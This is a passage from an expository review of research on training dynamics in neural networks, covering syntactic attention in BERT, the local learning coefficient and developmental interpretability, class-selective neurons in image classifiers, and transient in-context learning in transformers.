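The other pattern concerns grammar. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the word "ugly" modifies "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds". Some attention heads specialise in linking words that are related in one of these ways. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call this syntactic attention structure and studied it in BERT-style models, which learn by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. (Angelica Chen led this work, which is separate from the study by Chen, Luo and Pan of the texts behind induction heads.)

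Evidence from finished models was mixed. Earlier research had found that removing syntactic attention heads does more damage than removing others. But when Chen and colleagues compared 25 finished BERT models trained with different random seeds, those with stronger syntactic attention were no better at grammar.

To follow the pattern through training, the team found, for each kind of grammatical relation, the head whose strongest attention most often linked the related words. The score is the share of words that these best heads link to the right partner, and it does not depend on any particular head keeping its role. To test the ability itself, they used BLiMP, a set of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. A model should assign a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to "These patients do respect himself". Guessing would give a score of 50%.

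The team defined the onset of a change in a measure f as the step t at which its curve bends upwards most sharply, which is where this quantity is largest:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here Δ is a fixed number of steps. In all three of their training runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Grammatical accuracy began to rise sharply later in the same drop. Both rises were still abrupt when the team replaced accuracy with measures that change smoothly, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the abruptness.

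The order fits the idea that grammatical ability builds on syntactic attention, but other public BERT checkpoints can't confirm it. Five of the 25 models have saved checkpoints, but both changes seem to have happened within the first 20,000 steps, where the checkpoints are too far apart to separate them.

### Suppressing and encouraging syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues then changed the training objective to

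L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where L_BERT is the ordinary loss and γ is the strongest attention that any head pays between two grammatically related words. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the team tested the models after some further training.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | GLUE at 100,000 | BLiMP at 100,000 | BLiMP at 300,000 |
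|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training removed the sharp rise in grammatical accuracy and left accuracy 7 percentage points lower at 100,000 steps. The gap was 13 points at 300,000 steps, but this figure is less certain because both averages have standard errors of 5 points.

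The penalty also raised the suppressed models' loss, but a high loss is not enough to explain their lower grammar scores. The encouraged models had a far higher loss and much lower GLUE scores, yet they did as well on grammar as ordinary models.

The penalty may also have removed something else that grammar needs, which is harder to rule out. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the suppressed models also attended less to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a related factor could be responsible, but reply that when they shifted the onset of syntactic attention, grammatical ability still emerged after it. This supports a link between grammatical ability and either syntactic attention or something that develops along with it.

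Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical abilities. That seems too strong. At 100,000 steps, models with suppressed syntactic attention still scored 17 points above chance on BLiMP, compared with 24 for ordinary models. Chen and colleagues also say that the suppressed models eventually find other ways to handle some of the grammar. The results are good evidence that models learn grammar less well without syntactic attention. Some kinds of grammar may require it, but the averages show that it is necessary for only part of the models' grammatical ability.

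The encouraged models also help explain why the pattern and the ability were uncorrelated in finished models. Grammar in the encouraged models began to improve while their syntactic attention was still rising. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention only has to reach some threshold. If every finished BERT model is past that threshold, differences in the strength of the pattern would have little effect on grammar, even if a model without the pattern would do badly.

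### When the suppression ended

The effect of suppression depended heavily on when it stopped. Ending it after 3,000 steps made syntactic attention appear sooner and rise more sharply than in ordinary models, and gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps, both kinds of model had a loss of 1.55. With longer suppression, syntactic attention rose later and less, until there was no clear rise.

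In models that were suppressed throughout, the loss bent early, at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy. These models first got better at predicting a hidden word from long stretches of text, and only later from short ones. Their attention also depended less on the distance between words. The team thinks the models were relying on the general meaning of distant words. An ordinary BERT model may go through a similar stage, but the checkpoints were too far apart to tell.

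Lifting the penalty while this alternative was forming produced the worst models on every measure. Lifting it afterwards did less harm to the models' scores, even though syntactic attention never made its usual jump. This is another reason to doubt that grammar strictly requires the jump. The effects of timing also complicate claims about ease of learning. A short delay in syntactic attention helped for a time, while encouraging it from the start lowered the loss early in training but raised it later, so a pattern can speed up early learning and still compete with something more useful.

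### Grammar in other models

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, looked for the same order of events in models that read only from left to right. In Pythia, syntactic attention rose at about 512 million tokens, and accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply immediately afterwards. In small GPT-2-style models, accuracy improved from about 4 million tokens, stopped improving between 32 and 64 million, when syntactic attention emerged, and then rose again. Some grammatical ability therefore came before syntactic attention, at least in these small models.

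When Aoyama and Wilcox penalised syntactic attention in a two-layer model, accuracy fell, and a stronger penalty lowered it further. This agrees with the BERT result, although the comparison involves only three models.

Aoyama and Wilcox's main question was why language models become worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in training. People tend to read less expected words more slowly, and a model's probabilities match this pattern best around the time specialised heads form. Aoyama and Wilcox first ablated heads one at a time at checkpoints around that point. They looked for a correlation between how specialised a head was and how much removing it improved the fit to reading times. None of the correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

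They then trained models with a penalty on syntactic attention. These models generally ended up fitting reading times better, though the decline did not disappear completely. Specialised heads may therefore have changed what the model learned afterwards without any single head being responsible for the result. Ablating heads one at a time could also have missed an effect that several heads share.

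### Weak dependence in a finished model

Li's previous-token heads show that a finished model can depend heavily on a pattern that training did not require. A pattern may also matter during training but hardly be needed by the finished model. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, found a possible case in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects.

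The researchers gave the model sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. They then forced all four attention heads to attend only to the wrong noun, and scored the model's preference from 0 (it treats the bed as the subject) to 1 (it treats the flower as the subject). The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, but it should have fallen below 0.5 if the heads determined the subject.

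Even this drop may not be specific to the four syntax heads. Doing the same to four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of resampled comparisons, so the difference was not significant. On a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, the syntax heads did have a larger effect, and random heads exceeded it in only 3.5% of comparisons.

Other syntax heads do affect grammar in a finished model. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying three heads in Pythia 1B improved or maintained its accuracy on sentences such as "I know what she bought", where "what" is the object of a later verb. The two results are compatible because this study used different heads, a different model and a different kind of sentence, and because amplifying a head may help even if the model does not need it.

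Timkey and Linzen offer two explanations for the weak effect. GPT-2 may represent the subject in several places, so that other components make up for the disrupted heads. Alternatively, the heads may be vestiges that mattered more earlier in training, perhaps by helping the model learn grammar. They couldn't test this because GPT-2 has no public intermediate checkpoints, but they suggest running similar experiments on Pythia. If the heads are vestiges, forcing them to attend to the wrong noun should do more harm soon after they form than at the end of training.

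## The local learning coefficient as a marker of training stages

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the loss constrains a network's parameters. A change in the LLC can reveal that the network has reorganised even if nobody knows yet what has changed, whereas most of the measures described so far, such as excluded loss and the prefix-matching score, start from a known mechanism.

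The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded. The theory deals with statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's predictions.

### Measuring the room around a solution

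Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the measure by volume. Take parameters w* at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is higher by less than a small amount ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of this region. As ε shrinks, the region shrinks too, and for small ε its volume is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the LLC. (For some losses the volume also has a logarithmic factor, which leaves the exponent unchanged.) Three small examples show how it works.

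- If the loss is u², it stays below ε as long as u is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the interval 10 times shorter.
- If the loss is u⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. Making ε 100 times smaller now makes the interval only about 3 times shorter.
- If the loss is (u + v)², it is low wherever u and v nearly cancel. These points form a strip along the line v = −u, with a width proportional to ε^(1/2). Within a fixed neighbourhood the strip's length hardly changes, so the LLC is 1/2 despite there being two parameters.

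With a loss of u² + v², by contrast, a change in one parameter cannot offset a change in the other. The region where the loss is below ε is a disc of area πε, so the LLC is 1. If the data determine all d parameters of a model in this way, its LLC is d/2. Each direction in which the parameters can move without changing the loss lowers the LLC.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) does not measure how steep the loss is. If the loss is 100u² instead of u², the interval where the loss is below ε is ten times shorter at every ε, but its length is still proportional to √ε, so the LLC is still 1/2.

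### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Lau and colleagues disturb the parameters at random and record how much the loss rises, because nobody can directly measure a volume in millions of dimensions.

1. Measure the loss L(w*) at the checkpoint on a set of n examples.
2. Define a probability distribution over parameter settings that favours low loss and stays close to w*: p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The number β controls how strongly it favours low loss, and γ how strongly it pulls towards w*.
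3. Draw settings from this distribution by starting at w* and taking many small steps. Each step moves the parameters towards lower loss on a small batch of examples, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random noise. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD.
4. Average the loss over the draws, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by nβ:

estimate = nβ × (average L(w) − L(w*))

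The single-parameter examples show why this gives the right exponent. If the pull towards w* is weak enough to ignore, draws with a loss of u² have an average loss of 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. With u⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. With 100u², the draws stay ten times closer to the minimum, so their average loss is the same as with u². A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the result.

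Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the correct value is known from theory, and found it accurate. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of the previous update) all led to a lower LLC and better test accuracy. Most of these runs ended with a training loss near zero, so the training loss could not be used to distinguish them.

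The definition assumes that w* is a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. The sampler may then find weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative, although a true LLC never is. Suppose the loss is ½(u − 0.2)², the checkpoint is at u = 0, and nβ is 100. With a weak pull toward the checkpoint, the samples cluster around u = 0.2, with an average loss of 0.005. The loss at the checkpoint is 0.02, so the estimate is 100 × (0.005 − 0.02) = −1.5. The correct value at the minimum is 0.5.

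A stronger pull keeps the draws from getting that far. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that their estimates were stable throughout training when the pull was strong enough. They call the reason for this an open problem. The theory does not guarantee that the estimate is meaningful at an ordinary checkpoint, so the case for using it depends on whether it tracks changes that researchers can observe in other ways.

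### Reading stages from the curve

Hoogland and colleagues looked for such changes in two transformers. One was a language model with two attention-only layers and about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned a regression task. Each prompt had its own hidden vector t and gave examples of x and y that followed the rule y = t·x + noise. The model had to use these examples to predict y for another x.

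The team estimated the LLC at each checkpoint with the same sequence of batches and random noise, which made the curve smoother. They smoothed it further and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They treated each plateau, where the slope was zero or very close to it, as the boundary between two stages, reasoning that a network settles briefly between reorganisations. They found five stages in both models, then searched each stage for changes in behaviour and internal structure.

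| Model and stage | Steps | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Uses positions; learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthen |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning begins |
| Language 5 | from 17,000 | None |
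| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Predicts zero, the best answer without using the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the last normalisation layer shrink to zero |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue, and the loss of weights spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression 5 | from 320,000 | None |

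One of the clearest matches is at the first stage boundary in the language model's training. Removing the vectors that encode each token's position barely changed the loss before this boundary but made the model worse after it. Around the same point, the model's predictions came closest to the frequencies of token pairs in the training data.

Other changes match the stages less closely. The scores of the previous-token heads rose during both stage 3 and stage 4, so the boundary at step 8,500 does not cleanly separate their formation from that of the induction heads. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began using a shared part of the model's internal state in stage 2, before there was any sign of the circuit in their attention patterns or the model's output. The regression model's predictions were closest to zero slightly after its first stage ended.

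The LLC fell during the third language stage. Hoogland and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that interactions between heads may be involved. They have a partial explanation for the fall in the third and fourth regression stages. Once a normalisation weight is zero, many parameters connected to it no longer affect the output, so the loss constrains fewer parameters.

Nobody knows what, if anything, happened in the last stage of either model. The team's measures may have missed a change, and the LLC estimates for the language model were also noisy late in training. When the team repeated the language model's training with five random seeds, the first four stages appeared every time, but the fifth split into further stages in three of the runs. All five stages of the regression model appeared in all five repeats of its training.

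For the regression model, the LLC revealed more stage boundaries than simpler measures did. The loss curve clearly showed two of the four, and standard measures of the loss's curvature showed only one. But where the boundaries fall also depends on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the threshold for a plateau. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the procedure finds the stages automatically once those choices are fixed.

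The search for matching changes is harder to automate. The team already knew the boundaries when they looked for changes in each stage, and they used so many measures that some would probably have changed wherever the boundaries were. The match with induction heads is less open to this doubt, because Olsson and colleagues had already defined the main measures for other models. Comparing the real boundaries with randomly placed ones would show how often matches as good as those for the other stages arise by chance.

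### What the final LLC leaves out

Identifying the stages requires the LLC's curve over training, and the final weights give only the last point on that curve. In the regression model, the LLC rose during stage 2 and fell during stages 3 and 4, but its final value doesn't show this. Without the curve's plateaus, the final value also can't show how many stages there were or what the model learned in each.

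The final LLC may still contain a little information about how a model was trained. In the ResNet18 runs, for example, a low LLC went with a high learning rate, but also with small batches and more momentum, so even there one could not have identified the cause from the LLC.

### The case for developmental interpretability

The LLC is a central tool of developmental interpretability, a research programme that grew out of a meeting between researchers in singular learning theory and in AI alignment. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed explaining a trained network through the sequence of phase changes that produced it, much as developmental biologists explain an organism through its growth from an embryo. The programme's founders hope to detect when a network's structure changes and which weights are involved, so that researchers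 know where to apply other methods. Ideally, developers could also stop or change a training run when a dangerous capability begins to form.

Their theoretical argument rests on a formula of Watanabe's. Suppose a Bayesian learner, which weighs up all possible parameter settings in the light of the data, has seen n examples. It will favour the region of parameter space with the lowest free energy, which is roughly

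F = nL + λ log n

Here L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is the LLC there. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 50. Moving from the first region to the second lowers the loss term by 0.01n and raises the LLC term by 40 log n. With 10,000 examples, the loss term falls by 100 and the LLC term rises by 368, so the learner ends up with the simpler solution. With 100,000 examples, the loss term falls by 1,000 and the LLC term rises by 461, so it ends up with the more accurate one. The switch comes at about 43,000 examples. It can be sudden, because the learner moves from one region to another instead of gradually improving a single solution.

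This describes a Bayesian learner that receives more and more data, whereas a neural network is a single set of weights that changes step by step. The programme's founders acknowledge this gap but conjecture that most of the sudden changes seen in training are of the same kind as the Bayesian learner's, because both processes depend on the shape of the same loss. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post favourably, named two pieces missing from the theory, this link and an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models. Kosoy also doubted that phase changes should be the programme's central subject, since the theory might explain how networks generalise whether or not they learn in phases.

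The stages in which the LLC fell are also difficult to explain. The theory's standard examples involve jumps to a lower loss and a higher LLC. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say there is still no full explanation of these stages.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists four ways the programme could fail. Too few important structures might form in phase changes, or phase changes might be so frequent that studying them simplifies nothing. Each phase change might involve most of the network. Or researchers might understand individual phase changes but be unable to combine them into an account of the finished model. The later results are mainly relevant to the first possibility. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce visible plateaus in the LLC, so a long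 stage without a plateau could contain many smaller developments.

### Matching events afterwards

Barez and colleagues object that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective. Researchers have found transitions in its curve after training and matched them to events they already knew about, but nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

Daniel Murfet, one of the programme's founders, had partly answered this in a comment on the 2023 post. Murfet wrote that training and test performance lag behind a phase change, and that in the few cases studied so far, the learning coefficient had shown sooner that one was under way. But Murfet did not know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it started to form. Detecting a change early is also easier than predicting one that hasn't begun.

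The local learning coefficient (LLC) can also reveal changes that nobody knew to look for, which Hoogland and colleagues see as its advantage over progress measures like those for grokking. However, in their language model, the best-supported match between an LLC stage and a change in the model was with the formation of induction heads, which were already well known. The loss of normalisation weights in the regression model is a better example of what the LLC might add, because it was not obvious to look for.

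*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the method to a simple agent that learns the shortest path across a grid. The phases are periods of training in which the agent's regret, or shortfall from the best possible performance, stays roughly constant. In the first phase, the agent moves up or left with equal probability wherever it is. The estimated LLC of this phase was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 random seeds. This suggests that the same behaviour has a similar LLC in different runs, but the phases were already visible in the regret curve.

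Prediction is very important for monitoring a model during training, but less so for testing claims about its past, because the run is already over. A more useful safeguard for those tests would be to date the LLC boundaries and the changes in behaviour independently. For example, one team could publish the boundaries for a new run while another dated the behavioural changes without seeing those boundaries.

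### A bracket circuit in Pythia 1B

A good test of the LLC needs a mechanism that researchers have identified without using the LLC. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun ran such a test on a larger language model, Pythia 1B, by studying how it closes nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the correct closing bracket is a round one.

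The finished model is only moderately good at predicting the correct closing bracket. With four types of bracket, its top prediction was right 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually allowed at that point. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) by ablating and restoring components, among other tests. The early components identify each bracket and track which are still open. Later ones look up the type of bracket needed and turn it into a prediction. To check this account, they removed the part of the components' activity that represents the open brackets. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at around 60%.

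The list of 26 comes from the finished model, but to compare geometry with causal effects, Ji and colleagues measured all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. They moved each component's parameters by small random amounts and measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the unaltered checkpoint. On average, the change in the predictions is approximately

A·r² + B·r⁴

where r is the size of the movement. A is their basic measure of curvature, equal to half the trace of a matrix called the Fisher information. B captures the first departure from a simple parabola.

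Because this method compares predictions with the checkpoint's own, the change is zero at the checkpoint and can't be lower elsewhere. Every checkpoint is therefore an exact minimum, which solves the problem of negative estimates. The method also slightly changes what the estimate measures, which is now how tightly the model's current behaviour constrains a component, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

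To measure causal effects, the researchers set each component's output to zero and recorded how far the predictions moved. They then compared the changes in A from one checkpoint to the next with the changes in this ablation effect, after allowing for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components. (A value of 1 would mean that the two kinds of change always had the same ranking.)

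Most of this agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own ablation record with the median record across all components, the correlation fell only from 0.51 to 0.50. Using another randomly chosen component's record instead lowered it to 0.26. The correlation was only slightly higher for the circuit's components (0.56) than for the others (0.49). A change in A is therefore a reasonable sign that components in general are becoming more or less important to the predictions, but a poor guide to which component is taking on a role.

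### The trouble with the usual sampler

Ji and colleagues also tested SGLD, the sampler in the standard LLC estimator, and found that it does not stay near the checkpoint at this scale. With the reference software's settings and smaller step size, SGLD moved weights by a median of about three times their typical size. None of the 48 sampling runs ended in the region where the model's predictions were nearly unchanged. The LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases tested, because the sampler had in effect trained the model further on the test batch.

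With the settings from the researchers' earlier sweep, which followed the training data less closely, the loss at the final checkpoint rose from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing at random from the model's whole vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8, so the sampler had removed nearly all the predictive ability of the model whose surroundings it was supposed to measure.

A stronger pull towards the checkpoint does not solve the problem. To keep the weights close enough, γ would have to be about 700,000, compared with 100 in the reference software. At that strength, the draws depend almost entirely on the pull and the random noise, and hardly at all on the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend checking each draw and keeping only those that leave the predictions nearly unchanged.

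This doesn't invalidate the stages found in the much smaller models. Hoogland and colleagues tuned their sampler separately for each model and checked for runs that diverged or escaped to a better solution. But those checks are less strict than requiring the predictions to stay the same, so repeating the small-model studies with the stricter test would be useful.

The output of a sampler that strays too far can still be meaningful. In Pythia 1B, it had a correlation of 0.46 with how well a simple probe could read the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket from the model's internal state. None of the local measures tracked the probe's performance. But the correlation was only 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so the sampler's output would not help show when this information appeared.

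### Measures for single components

Two other measures are more informative about individual components. The first, which Ji and colleagues call the gain Fisher, is how strongly the predictions respond when a component's output is multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. Changes in the gain Fisher had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the component's ablation effect, but only 0.12 with the median record. After the researchers controlled for the gain Fisher, A had almost no remaining association with ablation.

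Some of that agreement is unsurprising, since turning an output down slightly is similar to turning it off. Still, the measure doesn't require choosing a replacement for the output, and it keeps the model close to its normal state, which partly answers Saphra's objection to ablation.

The second measure is closer to the LLC. It roughly counts the directions in which the model's behaviour constrains a component:

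q = ½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, and τ has the same role as nβ in the original estimator. A steep direction adds almost ½ and a flat one almost nothing. With a large τ, changes in q had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own ablation record and 0.13 with the median record. The correlation with the component's own record was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for the 26 in it.

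A component can become more important without becoming constrained in any new direction. Suppose an output is s·θ, where θ is a parameter with the value 1. Doubling s quadruples the squared error caused by setting θ to zero, but the local learning coefficient (LLC) of θ remains 1/2. Components in a circuit that has already formed seem to grow in this way, so a mechanism can still be getting stronger while the LLC is on a plateau.

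In theory, q should approach the LLC and level off as τ increases. In Pythia 1B it kept growing, by a factor of about 4 for each tenfold increase in τ over much of the range. So at this scale no single value could be reported as a component's LLC, and comparisons between checkpoints make sense only at the same setting.

Components can also constrain one another, as u and v did in the third example. The eight heads in Pythia's first layer can partly stand in for each other on the bracket task, so removing all of them does far more damage than one would expect from ablating each separately. The sum of their A values correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing them together (0.03). Ji and colleagues also developed a measure for pairs of components, which tracked such interactions weakly, with a median correlation between 0.14 and 0.16 for pairs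 in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs.

All of these results come from one training run and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate that avoided SGLD ranked the components much as ablation did on the artificial strings, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. The natural sample was small, with 177 closing brackets against 5,493 in the artificial one, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text. It is therefore hard to know how far the agreement extends beyond the task they designed.

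## Selective neurons and in-context learning that fades

A finished model can mislead researchers about its past in two ways. It may still contain a structure that mattered mainly early in training, so ablating that structure now can make it seem as if it never did anything. Researchers have suggested that selective neurons in image classifiers are an example. The model may also have lost an ability it once relied on, in which case researchers who see only the final weights have no reason to look for it. Small transformers, for instance, have been shown to learn to use their prompts and later stop doing so.

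### Suppressing selective neurons

A class-selective neuron in an image classifier responds much more strongly to one class of image than to the others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A score of 0 means that the neuron responds equally to every class, and 1 means that it responds to only one. (A "neuron" here is a channel, a single filter that the network applies at every position in the image.)

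Earlier researchers had ablated selective neurons in finished classifiers, often with little effect on accuracy. To find out whether a network needs to learn such neurons in the first place, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with selectivity as part of the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. This was applied to every layer except the output, with 20 random seeds per setting.

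| Network and images | Average selectivity | Effect of the penalty on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rises from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of about 20 | falls by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | from 0.35 to 0.03 | falls by about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the weakest setting. In ResNet18, a strong reward brought it down to about 25%.

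The penalty might have spread selectivity over combinations of neurons instead of reducing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations they could find. These also became less selective under the penalty, though hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers. The networks therefore needed much less selectivity than they normally learn, which leaves open why they learn it.

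### When selectivity matters

For *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50 networks for 90 epochs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured selectivity in checkpoints from every epoch. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's successive modules of layers. It then fell within a few epochs and settled at a lower level in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last.

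The team ablated neurons at different epochs, starting with the most selective. In the first and third modules, this did more damage early in training than later; the trend was less clear in the second. Ablating neurons in random order did even more damage in all three modules at every epoch. Selective neurons were thus more important early in training than later, but even then they mattered less than the average neuron.

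To test whether the early rise in selectivity helped training, Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the first three modules during different periods of it, with α = −20.

- With the penalty on from the start, accuracy was clearly lower, and it had not recovered after 60 epochs.
- With the penalty on from epoch 1 or any later epoch up to 5, the network did almost as well as an ordinary one.
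- With the penalty on for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20.

Ranadive and colleagues' conclusion that early selectivity is necessary for successful training is stronger than their results support, because the network that caught up reached normal accuracy despite missing the early rise. The harm also depended on the strength of the penalty. With α = −1, starting the penalty at epoch 0 rather than epoch 5 made little difference, and Leavitt and Morcos's ResNet18 improved under a mild penalty. A strong penalty on a network with random weights may also disrupt training for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Testing a different penalty of similar strength over the same epochs would help rule this out.

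The researchers attribute the early rise to the network being nearly linear at first, which would let early layers pass crude class information straight through to the output. They found that the activity of early and late layers was much more similar in the first few epochs than afterwards. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

The evidence that the selective neurons in the finished network are left over from this period is weaker than later accounts imply. Saphra's essay presents it as a finding, and Biderman and colleagues write in their 2026 position paper that Ranadive and colleagues showed it. But Ranadive and colleagues reported averages for modules and layers and did not follow individual neurons. Those averages would look the same whether the neurons selective at epoch 1 were still selective at epoch 90 or had lost their selectivity while others gained it.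 Since a channel keeps its place in the network, anyone with the checkpoints could settle this by comparing each channel's selectivity at the two epochs.

Ablations on the final weights were enough to show that the network no longer needs its most selective early neurons. Someone who knew only this result might reasonably have concluded that selectivity had never mattered, because the final weights could not show that it had peaked in the first epoch.

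### In-context learning that disappears

An ability lost during training is harder to notice than a leftover neuron. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports one such loss in transformers trained on a task with two possible solutions. Each prompt contained eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could use in-context learning by finding a match and copying its label. Each character also had the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters in its weights.

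Two tests distinguished these strategies. In one, the prompt showed two characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so only a model that used the prompt could score above 50%. In the other, the ninth character did not appear among the first eight, so only memorised labels could help.

Singh and colleagues trained models for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while accuracy on the memory test slowly rose. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the decline. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, and in-context learning seemed permanent in its models.

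Making the model deeper had no consistent effect on the fading, but making it wider, with more numbers to represent each item in the prompt, gave in-context learning a higher peak and a slower decline. This could mean that in-context learning and memorisation compete for space in the model's internal state, or that wider models are better at in-context learning. To separate these explanations, the team trained models on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Extra width consistently helped memorisation but not in-context learning, which supports the competition explanation.

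L2 regularisation, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, stopped in-context learning from declining for as long as the team trained the model. Singh and colleagues infer that in-context learning uses smaller weights than memorisation does. In grokking, similar pressure towards small weights removes an earlier memorised solution, whereas here it preserved a general solution that had come first. But very strong regularisation brought the fading back and also left the model unable to memorise the labels.

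Penalising only the weights in the attention layers did not prevent the fading, but penalising only those in the MLP layers or only those in the image encoder reduced it. Earlier research had found that transformers store much of their memorised information in MLP layers, so these results are further evidence that memorisation displaces in-context learning.

A model that has lost in-context learning and one that never had it both fail the random-label test, so nothing in the final weights would have prompted anyone to look for this history.

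### Strategies that compete and cooperate

It is odd that in-context learning appears at all if memorisation wins in the end. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Each prompt gave the model two labelled characters and a third to label.

The model's final strategy was a hybrid. It had memorised which label belonged to which character, but it used this memory only to choose between the labels in the prompt. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the model did little better than chance. When that label was present but attached to an unrelated character, the model chose it over the other label in the prompt 98.7% of the time.

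The team swapped the two labels in a prompt to see which strategy determined the model's answer. A model that relies on the prompt gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the model shifted from relying on the prompt to relying on memory.

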